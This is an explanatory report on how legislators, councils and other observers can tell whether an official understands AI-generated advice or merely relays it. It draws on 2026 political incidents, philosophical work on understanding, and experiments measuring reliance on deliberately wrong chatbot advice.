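# Telling whether a decision-maker understands or only relays AI advice

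## The question and a worked case

Decision-makers have always taken advice, such as ministers from civil servants and judges from expert witnesses. In the last few years, many have also begun to take it from AI systems, which give an answer with reasons in seconds. Anyone can then repeat both to a committee or a newspaper and sound much like someone who worked the matter out. This report is about how a listener can tell the difference.

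In this report, the decision-maker is the official or expert who gives the answer and is accountable for it. The advisory system is the AI system that supplied the answer. An observer is anyone who has to judge the decision-maker from outside, such as a legislator, an employer or a voter. Relaying means presenting the system's answer as one's own without understanding it.

Two cases from 2026 made the problem public. On 9 June Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of New Brunswick's legislature in Canada, read aloud during a speech, "Here's a more natural flowing version of that section", apparently a chatbot's note to whoever had asked for a redraft. He read out two more similar fragments, as TimesLIVE reported in *Canadian politician goes viral after ‘reading ChatGPT prompt’ during speech* (2026) after the clip spread in July. The same year, the South African government withdrew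 a draft AI policy after sources it cited proved not to exist.

Canada has had a case similar to South Africa's. In April, The Canadian Press (2026) reported that Lloyd Parrott, the energy minister of Newfoundland and Labrador, had reminded his opponents that reports submitted to their former government the year before cited sources that appeared not to exist.

All of these cases came to light through slips. Such slips are good evidence that somebody used a chatbot, or at least that nobody checked the text, but much weaker evidence about what the person knows. Oliver admitted using AI to help prepare his speaking notes and blamed the printing of the final version for the stray lines left in it. He also insisted that "the sentiment of my speech was certainly mine", according to IBTimes UK's *Viral Canadian Politician Who Read AI Slop in Speech Apologises*. He was opposing a bill to create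 a consumer advocate for the energy sector, on which the House resumed debate that day (journal of the Legislative Assembly of New Brunswick, 2026). His claim could be true, since a member can know exactly why he opposes a bill and still bring the wrong printout.

The details do count against him somewhat. According to *How Many Times Do I Have to Tell You?*, a post on the legal blog Lowering the Bar, the speech ran for 40 minutes and the first stray line came about 30 minutes in. Oliver read it through, read a second one a few minutes later, and stopped to excuse himself only during the third. So he probably wasn't following the meaning of what he was reading for much of the last ten minutes. But many people, including those who know their subject, stop listening to themselves half an hour into a prepared speech. His colleagues would have learned more by asking him one decent question about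 the bill than they did from the clip.

His colleagues did not ask one, even though they were professional rivals with good reason to challenge him and the error was about as obvious as such errors get. IBTimes UK noted that the chamber seemed to carry on as if nothing had happened. Internet users took several weeks to find the clip.

Speeches with no stray lines may also be relayed from a chatbot. Megan Mitton, a Green member of the same legislature, told reporters that she doubted Oliver was the only one and that she had noticed "lots of examples" that sounded AI-written. She may or may not be good at recognizing AI writing. Still, the known cases come from careless speakers, since anyone who reads a draft once before printing it will delete the chatbot's notes. Suppose that a leftover line survives in one relayed speech out of fifty (an invented figure). An observer who waits for leftover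 lines then misses the other forty-nine. The observer also has no grounds for trusting a clean speech, because it could come from someone who understands the subject or someone who only tidied up the chatbot's draft.

### Use, understanding and dependence

The argument that followed the Oliver clip went in circles, mostly because people were answering different questions. There are at least three:

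- Did the person use AI?
- Does the person understand the matter?
- Could the person manage without the AI?

One Facebook commenter quoted by TimesLIVE compared ChatGPT to the encyclopaedias of his youth and saw no reason to keep lawmakers from it. That is a defence of use. Another asked why a politician who relies on AI "to write and think for you" is there at all, which is a complaint about being unable to manage without it. The two men could both be right. In the reactions that NDTV collected in *Canadian Politician Reads AI Prompt During His Speech, Receives Flak Online* (2026), one user said that the real problem was Oliver's failure to read his own speech, and another had a problem with politicians using AI to generate speeches in the first place, since with AI "anybody off the street could be a politician". This last commenter starts from use and arrives at incompetence with nothing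 in between. The step is tempting, and it fails, because using AI and lacking understanding come apart in both directions:

| | Understands the matter | Does not understand the matter |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses AI** | An engineer has an advisory system draft a memo on a bridge repair, corrects two mistakes in it, and can explain what would change if traffic doubled. | A councillor reads out a system's paragraph on the bridge and cannot say why the repair has to come before winter. |
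| **Does not use AI** | A retired inspector works out the repair schedule from her own measurements. | A minister reads out a paragraph that a civil servant wrote, and is lost at the first question outside it. |

The problem in the bottom right cell is older than chatbots. Many legislators already read out words they had not written or thought about, and an observer who looks only for signs of AI will judge such people competent. The top left cell matters just as much, because an observer who treats AI use as proof of ignorance will unfairly condemn the engineer, who probably did the job faster by using it.

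That table relies heavily on the word "understands", which for now can mean grasping why something is so, well enough to explain it, apply it when the facts change and notice errors about it. The next section examines the concept in detail.

Being open about using AI doesn't show whether someone understands what it produced, either. In 2023 Tom Giffard, a member of the Senedd (the Welsh parliament), used ChatGPT to write a speech there and was open about it, as Legit.ng recalled in *Canadian Politician Mistakenly Reads ChatGPT Instructions Aloud during Formal Speech* (2026). The text had several oddities, including the phrase "long live darts". Giffard's audience knew he had used AI, but not whether he could have defended the speech under questioning or written a comparable one alone.

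A person can understand the system's advice and still be unable to manage without it. From here on, dependence means how much worse a person performs when the advice is taken away, and it comes in degrees. The engineer in the table may understand every line of the memo but need three weeks to produce one herself, because she is slow at a calculation the system did in an hour. She therefore depends on the system for anything urgent. A clerk who approves building permits with a system's help may not understand the reasons for the drainage rules, yet he hardly depends on the system if he can reach the same decisions from the printed manual when it fails.

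An observer therefore has to ask about dependence separately. This is easy to forget when an official has just explained something well, because it feels natural to assume they would also cope if the system were down.

### What an advisory system is and how people consult one

Most advisory systems today are large language models. A language model is a computer program that reads text and predicts the next token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. It adds that token to the text and predicts again, repeating this until the reply is complete. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting its billions of internal numbers each time it predicts wrongly. They then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions, rather than merely continue the text with likely words. Many current systems can also search the web, read documents that users attach and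 run calculations.

This account makes sense of both kinds of slip. When a user asks for a redraft, a chatbot usually replies with a sentence or two addressed to the user, then the redraft, and perhaps an offer to change it. Somebody who copies the whole reply copies those remarks too. The invented source comes from the model predicting text. References have a very regular form (a name, a year, a likely title), so a model that has not looked anything up can still produce a perfectly formed reference to a source that doesn't exist.

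A user can get the reasons for an AI system's answer the same way as the answer itself, by asking. The justification will generally be fluent and relevant, and often correct, but the user can repeat it without having followed any of its steps. Before such systems existed, an official who could give the reasons for a figure had normally worked through them, or at least sat down with someone who had, so observers got used to treating the ability to give reasons as a sign of understanding.

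Before a meeting, a decision-maker usually consults a chatbot by pasting in a long report and asking for a summary, a recommendation and a list of the questions opponents are likely to raise, with an answer to each. The decision-maker can then ask follow-up questions. Some people learn a great deal this way, while others just print the list. Often an assistant does the asking and the decision-maker sees only a briefing note, possibly without knowing that a chatbot wrote it. In Oliver's case, NDTV suggested that he or an assistant may have pasted in a series of bullet points. If Oliver wrote those points himself, the system only polished his argument, but if a chatbot wrote them too, he may have had no argument of his own.

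During a meeting, a decision-maker with a phone or laptop can type a question into an AI system and read the reply while appearing to look at notes. A program that transcribes the meeting can pass each question to the system as someone asks it, so the decision-maker doesn't have to type. To others at the table, this looks like glancing at a screen, which is normal in most meetings. The exchanges may leave records, and "Records, disclosure and legal rules" covers who can see them.

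### The flood barrier

Oliver's speech is hard to reason from because nobody outside his office knows what he asked the chatbot for or what he knew about the bill. This section therefore uses an invented case, which later sections will return to.

A town on a river wants a flood barrier. The responsible water official appears before the town council and recommends a height of 4.2 m. The river has a 1% chance of reaching 3.7 m in any given year, and the other 0.5 m is a safety margin. The official explains that the 1% level is a common standard for protecting housing, and that the margin allows for waves and for error in the estimate. The council does not know that the figures and the reasons all came from an advisory system the official consulted the day before.

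The 1% figure is the chance in any one year, so such floods need not come once a century. If the chance is the same every year and each year is independent of the others, the probability of at least one flood that reaches 3.7 m within n years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 26% over 30 years, roughly the life of a mortgage, and about 63% over 100 years. The 3.7 m is also an estimate. It comes from fitting a curve to the highest level recorded in each past year and reading off the level that has a 1% chance on that curve. A longer record would shift it, and so would a new housing estate upstream that sends rain into the river faster. The margin exists partly because the estimate could be wrong.

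Two officials could give the council this same recommendation, word for word, after consulting the same system. One knows everything in the last paragraph and could have explained it to the council, while the other knows only the wording of the recommendation. The barrier would be the same height in both cases. That height could also be right in both cases, since a relayed answer can be correct, and an official who understands floods very well can still get one wrong. Having an independent engineer check the 4.2 m figure would therefore help the council judge the barrier, but it would give them very little evidence of whether the official understood the recommendation.

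The observer here is a council member with perhaps ten minutes for questions and no training in hydrology. The member has to judge whether the official understands why the barrier should be 4.2 m high, and how much worse the official would do without the system. The member can't see either of these directly, but can ask questions and notice how the official talks.

Suppose the member asks whether the town could save money by building to 4.0 m. An official who understands will see that the 1% level stays the same and the cut comes entirely out of the margin, which falls from 0.5 m to 0.3 m, so the town would be relying more heavily on the estimate of 3.7 m. An official who knows only the sentences on the page will probably flounder, because none of them covers this question. But if there is a laptop open on the table, the system can supply that answer too, and the member will again wonder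 whether a good answer came from the official or the system.

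## What understanding is and what shows it

A council member who suspects the water official of only relaying AI advice needs some idea of what an official who understood it would have that a relayer lacks. Both would have the right height for the barrier and may also have the right reasons for it. Philosophers have worked on a closely related problem for more than twenty years, mostly without AI in mind. They ask what is missing when someone has a correct explanation but still doesn't understand.

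People speak of understanding theories, languages and each other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls understanding a "protean concept". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* separates understanding why something is so from understanding a whole subject. An official could understand why a barrier should be 4.2 m high but know little else about rivers. That may be enough for a council voting on the barrier, though a council hiring a water official would want more.

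### Being right, being told and feeling sure

An official who guessed 4.2 m and happened to be right has a true belief, but neither knowledge nor understanding. Knowledge is harder to separate from understanding, because people know many things on someone else's word. Grimm's *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* retells an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A family comes home to find that their house has burned down, and the fire chief tells their young son that faulty wiring caused it. The chief is reliable and the boy believes him, so the boy now knows the cause. According to Pritchard, the boy still doesn't understand why the house burned down, because he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire.

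The philosopher Alison Hills makes the same point with a case that needs no technical knowledge. Suppose that eating meat is wrong because of what animals suffer on modern farms, and that somebody accepts both the verdict and the reason from an authority she rightly trusts. If asked about fish, or about animals raised in better conditions, she may have no answer because she can't apply the reason to a new case. An official who has only the system's sentences is in the same position when the member asks about a 4.0 m barrier.

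Grimm thinks Pritchard and Hills draw the line too sharply. The boy might just accept the chief's answer and repeat it to his friends. But if he also sees that the house would still be standing had the wiring been sound, Grimm says he understands a little. The chief understands much more, because he knows how bad wiring starts fires. Similarly, a cook knows that onions are making his eyes water, while a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible can also say which other vegetables would do it. The chemist can answer more of what the philosopher James Woodward calls "What if things were different?" questions.

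Hills and Grimm both look at how a person handles changed cases, so for an observer the two views are nearly equivalent. On Grimm's view, one good answer about a changed case shows some understanding but not how much. He also doubts that anyone can really believe "this happened because of that" with no grasp at all of the connection. Someone who seems to believe it without that grasp may be parroting the words, or may believe only that whatever the chief said is true. Much relaying fits the second description, as when the official sincerely believes that whatever the system said about the barrier is right but has no view about waves or river records.

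An official who says "yes, I understand this" may be honest and still mistaken, so neither sincerity nor the feeling of having understood is much help to an observer. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding is not transparent, meaning that a person can believe they have it and be wrong. Malfatti (2021), in *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?*, gives the example of a horoscope that fits a partner's mood swings together with everything else one believes about his personality, yet gives no understanding of the moods. Advisory systems write clear explanations, and a reader can easily mistake the clarity of the text for their own grasp of the subject.

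### What the official would have to do

According to Hills, whether someone understands why something is true depends on what they can do with the reasons for it. Four abilities on her list matter most to an observer: following someone else's explanation, explaining it in one's own words, drawing the conclusion from the reasons, and drawing the corresponding conclusion in a similar case.

Officials need something more, because they have to act. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, points out that a person can understand why something is so and miss how it bears on what to do. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, builds action into the definition: to understand why something is so, a person must be able to form rational intentions from the explanation across a range of conditions. A person who sees how the reasons hold together should also notice when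 somebody gets one of them wrong. With those two additions, the signs in the flood-barrier case look like this:

| Ability | What an official who understands might do | What a relayer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an explanation | An engineer mentions that the river gauge was in a different place before 1990. The official asks whether anyone has corrected the older readings, since the 3.7 m rests on them. | Thank the engineer for an important point. |
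| Explain in one's own words | Explain the 0.5 m margin to a resident who thinks it is padding for the builder. | Recite a second version that the system wrote for the public. |
| Draw the conclusion from the reasons | Told that a longer record puts the 1% level at 3.9 m, propose about 4.4 m, or slightly less if the longer record has made the estimate more certain. | Add 0.5 to 3.9. |
| Handle a similar case | Asked about a bank that protects grazing land, say that the town might accept more frequent floods there and build lower. | Apply the 1% level and the 0.5 m margin again. |
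| Notice an error | Correct a colleague who says that after one 3.7 m flood the town is safe for a century. | Let it pass. |
| Act on the reasons | Told that this year's money stops at 3.9 m, ask for foundations that can carry the rest later and a warning plan until then. | Repeat that the recommended height is 4.2 m. |

Following an explanation is the weakest of these signs, because polite listening looks the same. Putting things in one's own words is weaker evidence than it used to be, because a system will reword anything on request. The member can learn more from changed cases, errors and decisions about action, provided the official did not see them coming and has no system to consult. Even then, a relayer can answer partly from common sense. In the row with 3.9 m, anybody can add half a metre, so the evidence is in the remark about certainty. An official who understands may also fail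 one of these tests because of nerves or a badly worded question, so a single failure should not count for much.

A resident with a new 30-year mortgage asks what the 1% level means for her. The official tells her that the chance of reaching that level at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. An official who only relays AI advice could have memorized that answer, so the member should listen for what the official concludes from it.

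A town without a barrier has roughly one chance in four of flooding over thirty years, which is much worse than the phrase "hundred-year flood" suggests. The resident might object that thirty years at 1% a year should make 30%. An official who understands can explain that adding the yearly chances gives the average number of flood years, 0.3, which counts a period with two flood years twice.

Another council member then concludes that the new barrier has a 26% chance of failing. The mistake is natural, and it is useful to the observer. The 26% is the chance of a 3.7 m flood, which a 4.2 m barrier should hold back. It would be the chance of the river reaching the top of the barrier only if the 3.7 m estimate were half a metre too low, and the margin is there partly to guard against such an error.

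None of this takes much calculation. Suppose building upstream doubles the yearly chance of a flood to 2%. The 30-year chance rises to about 45%, which is less than double, because some of the extra floods fall in periods that would have had one anyway. An official who says "a lot more, but not quite twice as much" has shown more understanding than one who reads 45% off a screen. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, whom Grimm cites, hold that a person understands a theory when they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact sums.

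### Lucky and slightly false explanations

An official could do everything in the table and still have got the explanation by luck. Jonathan Kvanvig and Grimm disagree about whether that matters. Kvanvig takes understanding to be a body of information together with "the grasping of explanatory connections" within it (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his 2003 book, *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*). His definition doesn't include how the person got the information. In a case adapted from his, a reader in a room full of falsified history books happens to pick up the only accurate one. She learns from it that the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America in the 18th century because of their superior horsemanship. Most philosophers would deny that she knows this, since she could so easily have picked up a false book. Kvanvig thinks she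 can still understand it, but Grimm argues that this sort of luck spoils understanding just as it spoils knowledge.

Suppose that the official's system often invents river data but happened to get it right this time, and that the official then worked carefully through the reasons. The official will answer every question about floods well, so those questions won't reveal the luck, but asking how the official checked the 3.7 m would. Kvanvig's view seems to fit better with what the council wants to know about the person, but the council should also ask about the checking, since the next figures may be wrong.

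Hills holds that a person can understand why something is so only through a true explanation. Catherine Elgin is more permissive, because scientists understand a great deal through theories that are strictly false. Physicists, for instance, explain the behaviour of gases with a model whose molecules have no size. The flood calculation has a similar flaw, since it treats the chance as the same every year, which is false on a river where people keep building upstream. An official who uses the calculation and knows where it breaks down surely understands more than one who refuses to use it. Malfatti sets a sensible limit by requiring that most of what a person comes to believe through the explanation be at least approximately true. An official whose account of the river is badly wrong doesn't understand the river, even if they understand the account and answer questions about it fluently.

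### Whether understanding can be handed over

If the boy at the burned house lacks understanding, the obvious remedy is to tell him more. Several philosophers, Hills, Pritchard and Linda Zagzebski among them, think that telling can't do the whole job. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person can come to know something, including the reason for it, by accepting the word of a source they have good grounds to trust.
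2. To understand why something is so, a person must grasp how the reasons support it, and so be able to use those reasons in the ways that Hills lists.
3. Accepting somebody's word does not by itself give a person that grasp, which takes thinking of their own.
4. So a speaker can hand over knowledge of the reasons without handing over understanding.

Few people dispute the first premise, and Grimm disputes how demanding the second should be. The argument depends mostly on the third. An electrician who is told that faulty wiring caused the fire understands immediately because she supplies the rest from what she already knows about wires and heat, which the boy who heard the same words couldn't do. So the premise isn't refuted by the fact that people often come to understand things by being told, though that fact can make it look plainly false. This fits Zagzebski's description of teaching,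 in which a good teacher recreates the conditions that produce understanding and hopes that the student will acquire it.

That is how two officials can read the same answer from the same system and only one of them comes away understanding it.

Malfatti replies that understanding is far more social than this argument suggests, and she describes three ways a person can owe their understanding to someone else. She calls these kinds of dependence, but she means where the understanding came from and who deserves credit for it, not how badly the person does when the advice is no longer available.

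Sometimes another person only prompts us to think. According to legend, the young Werner Heisenberg watched a man walk through a dark park in Copenhagen, visible only under the streetlamps, and began to wonder whether electrons might really be nowhere between interactions. Heisenberg owed the man something, but he did all the thinking himself.

Another person can also lead someone through every step of the reasoning. Sherlock Holmes works out from a victim's damp coat and dry umbrella that she had come from Cardiff, and takes Watson through how he did it. Watson then has the reasons himself and no longer needs Holmes. But he would never have reached the conclusion alone, so Malfatti gives Holmes the credit. She also credits Holmes when he leads Watson to a full explanation of the death.

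In Malfatti's last kind of case, one person's understanding continues to depend on another's. In one example, Holmes concludes that a runaway orangutan climbed through a window and killed a woman in a locked apartment. Watson follows the theory and sees how it accounts for the scene, but he takes Holmes's word that no other explanation is better. Malfatti says Watson understands the death partly because Holmes does.

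Her cases show that a person can owe most of their understanding to someone else. They do less to weaken the argument about testimony, because she grants that Watson had to understand the theory for himself. The two sides disagree mainly about credit. Both can accept that an official led through every step by a system may understand the barrier as well as someone who worked it out alone.

The orangutan case is the closest to an official with a good advisory system. Such an official can explain the 4.2 m properly, but when the member asks why the town should build a barrier rather than a reservoir upstream, the official can say only that the system compared the options. Malfatti expects the objection that someone who really understood could make the comparison, and answers that understanding comes in degrees and that nobody should demand so much of Watson. That is fair to Watson, who is an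 assistant, but the official is asking the council to choose one option over the others and so needs to explain the comparison too.

There is also some doubt about what the official is relying on. Holmes has good grounds for his theory and could give them. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models have no such grounds of their own, but reliably pass on information whose basis people established earlier. If so, the official is relying on the hydrologists whose work went into the system, without knowing who they are. Hila also expects reliable answers to discourage people from trying to understand them. This argument is theoretical and Hila does not measure the effect, but most people who have used a calculator for years will find it plausible. Other writers would say that the official and the system understand the barrier jointly,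 a claim taken up in "Whether a decision-maker needs to understand".

### Talking about the work and doing it

Water officials may understand a curve fitted to river records even though they don't usually fit such curves themselves. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work of a specialist field, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the field's language without that ability.

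The term came out of Collins's fieldwork. Collins and Evans (2015) recall in *Expertise Revisited I* that he immersed himself among gravitational-wave physicists from the mid-1990s and was joining in their technical conversations by the end of the decade. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project. Drawing on a disaffected scientist from the project, Collins claimed that the team didn't yet understand the noise in its 40-metre prototype well enough to build detectors 4 kilometres long. Barish replied that the prototype was already about as sensitive to movement as the large detectors needed to be, and that the rest was engineering. Collins was able to take part in this dispute about whether a $100 million machine was ready to build, even though he was not a physicist.

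Collins and Evans claim that such people can acquire a complete understanding of a field through its language alone. They use "understanding" to mean what shows up in conversation, and say it can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. In its boldest form, their claim is that no test using only language could distinguish the best interactional experts from people who do the work. They call this a conjecture and admit that it is hard to test. A fair test would have to show that the people who failed had every chance to learn the language, and that the people who passed had learned from talk alone. The section "What observers go by and how often they are wrong" covers Collins's own attempt to pass as a physicist.

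The water official mostly needs interactional expertise, which means being able to follow what the engineers say, notice when two of them disagree and what about, and put the council's worries to them in a form they can answer. Some officials must also be able to do technical work themselves, such as a duty officer who reads the gauges at night and decides when to close the floodgates. Officials also have a skill that a hydrologist may lack entirely, which is weighing a flood barrier against a school within a budget and the law.

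One evening with an advisory system can give an official the vocabulary of a field but is unlikely to produce interactional expertise. Collins and Evans describe this expertise as the product of immersion in a community's talk, which carries much tacit knowledge beyond the words and grammar, and they suspect that it decays without regular contact with people who do the work. Months of conversation with a system might do better, but on their account the official would still lack the contact with practitioners that keeps the language accurate. A council member, like anyone else, has to test for interactional expertise through talk, which a language model can produce. Interactional expertise, the kind most officials need, is therefore the easier of the two kinds to fake in a ten-minute conversation.

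### Three hard cases

An official who has memorised the system's explanation and its answers to twenty likely follow-up questions will seem, for a while, to have all the abilities Hills describes. But the barrier's height depends on factors including the 1% level, the length of the river record, the waves, the building upstream and the value of what stands behind the barrier. If each of these five can go up, go down or stay the same, the situation can change in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 ways, and twenty answers cover about one in twelve of them. An official who understands which way each factor moves the height, and why, can respond to these changes without memorised answers.

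So the memoriser doesn't understand in Hills's sense, but probably grasps something, because it is hard to learn twenty answers about one barrier without starting to see a pattern in them. Grimm doubts whether anyone can believe an explanation with no grasp of it, which also suggests that the memoriser has some. Nobody would memorise all 242 answers, but an official with an open laptop can look them up.

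A lock-keeper who has worked the river for thirty years has the opposite problem. He opens the sluices at the right moment, knows that the water has come up faster since the new estate was built, and would distrust a gauge reading that was wrong by 20 cm. When asked why, he says that you get a feel for it. He fails one of Hills's tests, since he can't give the explanation in his own words. On Grimm's account, though, understanding is mainly a grasp of how things in the world depend on one another, and putting that into words is secondary. The keeper seems to understand the river in this sense, and an observer could check by showing him a set of gauge readings and asking what he would do. His inability to explain would make him a poor witness before the council, which has to hear reasons before it spends the money, but it doesn't show that he is only relaying advice.

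The most common case is probably an official who understands only part of the advice. She can explain the 1% level, including the 26%, but doesn't know where the 0.5 m margin comes from. *Explicating objectual understanding*, a paper on understanding whole subjects, treats this as normal and describes understanding as a matter of degree in three respects: how well the person can use the theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified the person is in holding it. Saying without qualification that someone "understands" then means they are above some threshold. Malfatti suggests that how well a person needs to grasp an explanation depends on the problem they have to solve.

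Whether the half-understanding official knows enough depends on what the council is deciding. She knows the part that matters if the question is whether the town needs a barrier at all. But if the council is voting on the cheaper 4.0 m barrier, which reduces only the margin, she can't tell them anything from her own understanding.

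## Reliance: how far a person follows AI advice

A water official who only relays the system's advice follows it exactly, but so does one who checks the 4.2 m figure and finds nothing wrong with it. Counting how often people follow a system's recommendations therefore reveals little about whether they understand them. Researchers have learned more by controlling the advice, especially by making some of it wrong, because an official who understands should reject wrong advice more often than one who doesn't.

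Reliance is how far a person's decision follows the advice they received. It is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Trust and reliance can differ. For example, a duty officer facing a rising river may distrust the forecasting system but follow it anyway because no other guidance is available. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make the same general point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They also warn that people can trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

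Asking people how much they rely on a system is only slightly better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A council member who asks the official "do you lean on this system much?" may get an honest answer, but it would be weak evidence of how often the official follows the system's advice.

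Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To measure it, a researcher has to know which advice was right, and for a single council decision that may take years to find out.

### Weight of advice

Many experiments use a set-up called the judge-advisor system, for which Raees and Papangelis cite a 1995 paper by the psychologists Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley. The participant, or judge, makes a first estimate, receives advice and then makes a final estimate. When the estimates are numbers, researchers can calculate how far the judge moved:

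weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose an official estimates that the barrier should be 3.8 m high before opening the system. The system recommends 4.2 m, and she settles on 4.1 m. Her weight of advice is (4.1 − 3.8) / (4.2 − 3.8) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75, meaning she moved three quarters of the way from her estimate to the system's. The weight would have been 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it completely. If her first estimate had been 4.2 m, the formula would have divided by zero, because it can't measure how far a person follows advice they already agree with.

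Whether a weight of 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If her errors and the system's are independent, and neither's estimates tend to be too high or too low, the weight on the advice that minimizes expected squared error is V₁ / (V₁ + V₂), where V₁ and V₂ are the average squared errors of her estimates and the system's. Her weight of 0.75 is therefore best if V₁ is three times V₂, but too high if the two are equally accurate, since the best weight is then 0.5.

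Even a perfect weight of 0.75 doesn't show how an official reached her figure. One official might move up from 3.8 m because she realises it leaves almost no margin for error in the estimate of the 1% level, and stop at 4.1 m because the site is sheltered and the waves will be small. Another might also move up to 4.1 m, but because the system is usually right, and stop 0.1 m short of its advice so that the figure looks like her own.

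Suppose the system mistakenly recommends 5.2 m. If the second official again moves three quarters of the way, she will propose 4.85 m. Her colleague will want to know where the extra metre came from. Averages over many people are even less informative, because a group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice or that half the group copied it and the other half ignored it.

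### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

Many decisions are choices between options, such as approving or refusing a permit. For these, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures:

- Relative AI reliance looks at questions where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of them on which the person switches to the right answer.
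- Relative self-reliance looks at questions where the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them on which the person keeps the right answer.

Both measures leave out questions on which the person's first answer agrees with the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can tell on those questions whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgment.

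Suppose that two officials each answer the same 40 questions, every one with two possible answers, and that they happen to start with the same first answers:

| First answer | Advice | Number of questions | Official A ends up right | Official B ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 |
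| Total | | 40 | 27 | 31 |

Official A's relative AI reliance is 9/12, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 2/8, or 25%. So she adopts the system's answer in three quarters of disagreements, whether she or the system is right, and isn't telling good advice from bad. Her score still rises from 24 before the advice to 27 after it, which would please an employer who looked only at the improvement. But she would have scored 28 by copying the system every time.

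Official B's relative AI reliance is also 75%, but so is her relative self-reliance. She finishes with 31, more than either she or the system achieved alone. Accuracy, which 16 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review reported, would have shown that both officials improved, but not that only one was judging the advice.

The rates are unreliable unless they are based on many questions. With only eight questions in a row of the table, one different answer moves the percentage by 12.5 points. The rates also rely on hindsight about which advice was wrong. If a system is right 99 times in 100, following it can be reasonable even on the occasion when it is wrong. A low relative self-reliance may therefore come from a sensible policy, but it still means that the official didn't recognise the error, which matters when an observer is assessing understanding.

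### Planting errors

Waiting for a system to make mistakes naturally is slow, and at the time nobody knows which answers are the mistakes. A planted error is a deliberate mistake put into advice to see whether the person catches it. A test for water officials might go like this:

1. The examiner collects past or invented cases whose answers experts agree on.
2. The examiner writes advice for each case in the system's usual style, leaving most of it correct and putting a mistake into the rest.
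3. The official gives a first answer, reads the advice, gives a final answer and notes anything wrong with the advice.
4. The examiner compares how often the official rejected wrong advice with how often the official rejected right advice.
5. The examiner tells the official where the planted errors were.

The fourth step matters because an official who rejects everything will catch every error.

Airports apply the same idea during real shifts. "Threat image projection" software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the screener should respond as if the threat were real. The software then reveals that the threat was fake and records whether the screener caught it. Supervisors can use these records to calculate each screener's catch rate without anyone carrying a weapon to the checkpoint.

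How much understanding a person shows by catching an error in AI advice depends on the error. Anyone will question a barrier 42 m high, and anyone who checks the sum will notice that a memo adds 0.5 to 3.7 and gets 4.3. But a person needs some grasp of yearly probabilities to object to the sentence "The river reached 3.7 m two years ago, so the town can expect a long quiet period".

An examiner could also leave the height correct and make only the reason wrong. An official who checks the height against another source will then find no error, and only someone who follows the reasoning will object. Raees and Papangelis describe a study by Morrison and colleagues that extended Schemmer's measures to cover cases where the answer is right and the explanation is wrong, or the reverse.

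Examiners should also deliberately leave important facts out of some of the advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a psychologist follows wrong advice despite having information against it, from errors of omission, in which a psychologist fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A memo that never mentions the housing estate upstream would test for errors of omission, because every sentence in it could be true and an official who checks only what is on the page would approve it.

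### Experiments with wrong advice

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people a chatbot that they had set up to sometimes give wrong answers. Participants solved seven short problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions bring a wrong answer to mind at once. The best-known question asks for the price of a ball, given that a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

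The first of three experiments had 359 participants and took place in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone. The other 238 had ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside each problem and could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer on some problems, chosen at random, and the intuitive wrong answer on the others, each with a short explanation.

Participants opened the chatbot on a little over half the problems. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answers were correct and 31.5% when they were wrong. They were also more confident than people working alone (77.0% against 65.3%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

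Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny. People may do this partly because of how the systems write. Wharton Executive Education (2026) quotes Shaw as saying that AI speaks with confidence and "rarely says a subject is outside its area".

The 79.8% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got more than half of the problems wrong, presumably often with the same intuitive answers that the chatbot gave. Someone who already thought "10 cents" and then read "10 cents" hasn't been swayed by the chatbot. Shaw and Nave did not collect first answers, so they can't separate these people from those the chatbot misled. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of influence, and it is large given that participants didn't open the chatbot on nearly half of the problems.

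The word "surrender" is also stronger than the data support. Participants who worked through the chatbot's explanation but missed the flaw are counted as having surrendered, along with those who copied the answer without reading it, even though the first group did not stop thinking.

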